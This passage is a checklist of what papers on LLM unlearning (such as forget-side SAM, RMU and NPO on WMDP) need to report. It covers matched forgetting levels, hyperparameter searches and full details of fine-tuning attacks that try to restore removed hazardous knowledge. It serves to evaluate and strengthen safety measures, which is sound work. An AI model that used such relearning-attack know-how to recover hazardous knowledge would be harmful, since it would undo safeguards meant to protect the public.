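The evidence a paper needs depends on what it claims. To show that a new method does less damage than forget-side SAM, researchers need a comparison at equal forgetting. To show that it is more robust, they also need an attack that the base loss fails. In either case, readers can judge the result only if the paper gives the following:

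1. **The base loss of each method.** If the new method uses RMU and the baseline uses NPO, the gap may come from the losses. The base loss alone should appear in the table as well.
2. **Utility at several levels of forgetting.** Two or three matched levels are enough to show whether the curves cross. One level should be close to what a model without the knowledge would score.
3. **The search for each method.** This means the radius, the range, the number of trials and the score that decided between them. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, as it did for forget-side SAM in the SAUL experiments on WMDP, the range was probably too narrow.
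4. **The optimizer, learning rate and stopping rule.** The paper should also give the prediction loss on the forget text when training stopped.
5. **The attack in full.** Readers need the number of examples and passes, the learning rates, any overlap with the test questions, and the worst result over all checkpoints. The original model should go through the same attack, as in Deeb and Roger's test.
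6. **Scores before and after the attack.** A low final score can come from deeper forgetting at the start, slower recovery or both.
7. **Learning on an unrelated task.** Without it, a defence that blocks all learning looks the same as one that blocks only the forgotten knowledge.
8. **Variation between runs and the number of test questions.** The error bars in the RepSelect paper show the spread among the ten best settings, which isn't the same as the spread when one setting runs again with a new seed. Its biosecurity test also has only 95 questions.
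9. **Any change to the published baseline.** For Sharp Min–Max, this includes the mask, the share of weights in the forget part, and whether those weights have the largest or the smallest gradients.
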